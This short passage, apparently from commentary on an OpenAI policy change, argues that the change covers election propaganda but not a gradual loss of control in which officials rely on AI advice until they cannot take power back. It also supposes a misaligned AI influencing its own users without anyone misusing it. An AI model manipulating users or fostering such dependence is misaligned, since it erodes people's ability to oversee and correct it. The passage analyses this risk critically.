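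The change makes sense for election propaganda, which other campaigns can answer and which rarely kills anyone directly. It makes less sense for a slow loss of control, in which officials come to rely on an AI's advice until they can no longer take power back. That harm wouldn't be immediate, but it could be irreversible. OpenAI's other measures also deal mainly with people who misuse its models, but a misaligned AI could influence its own users without anyone misusing it.
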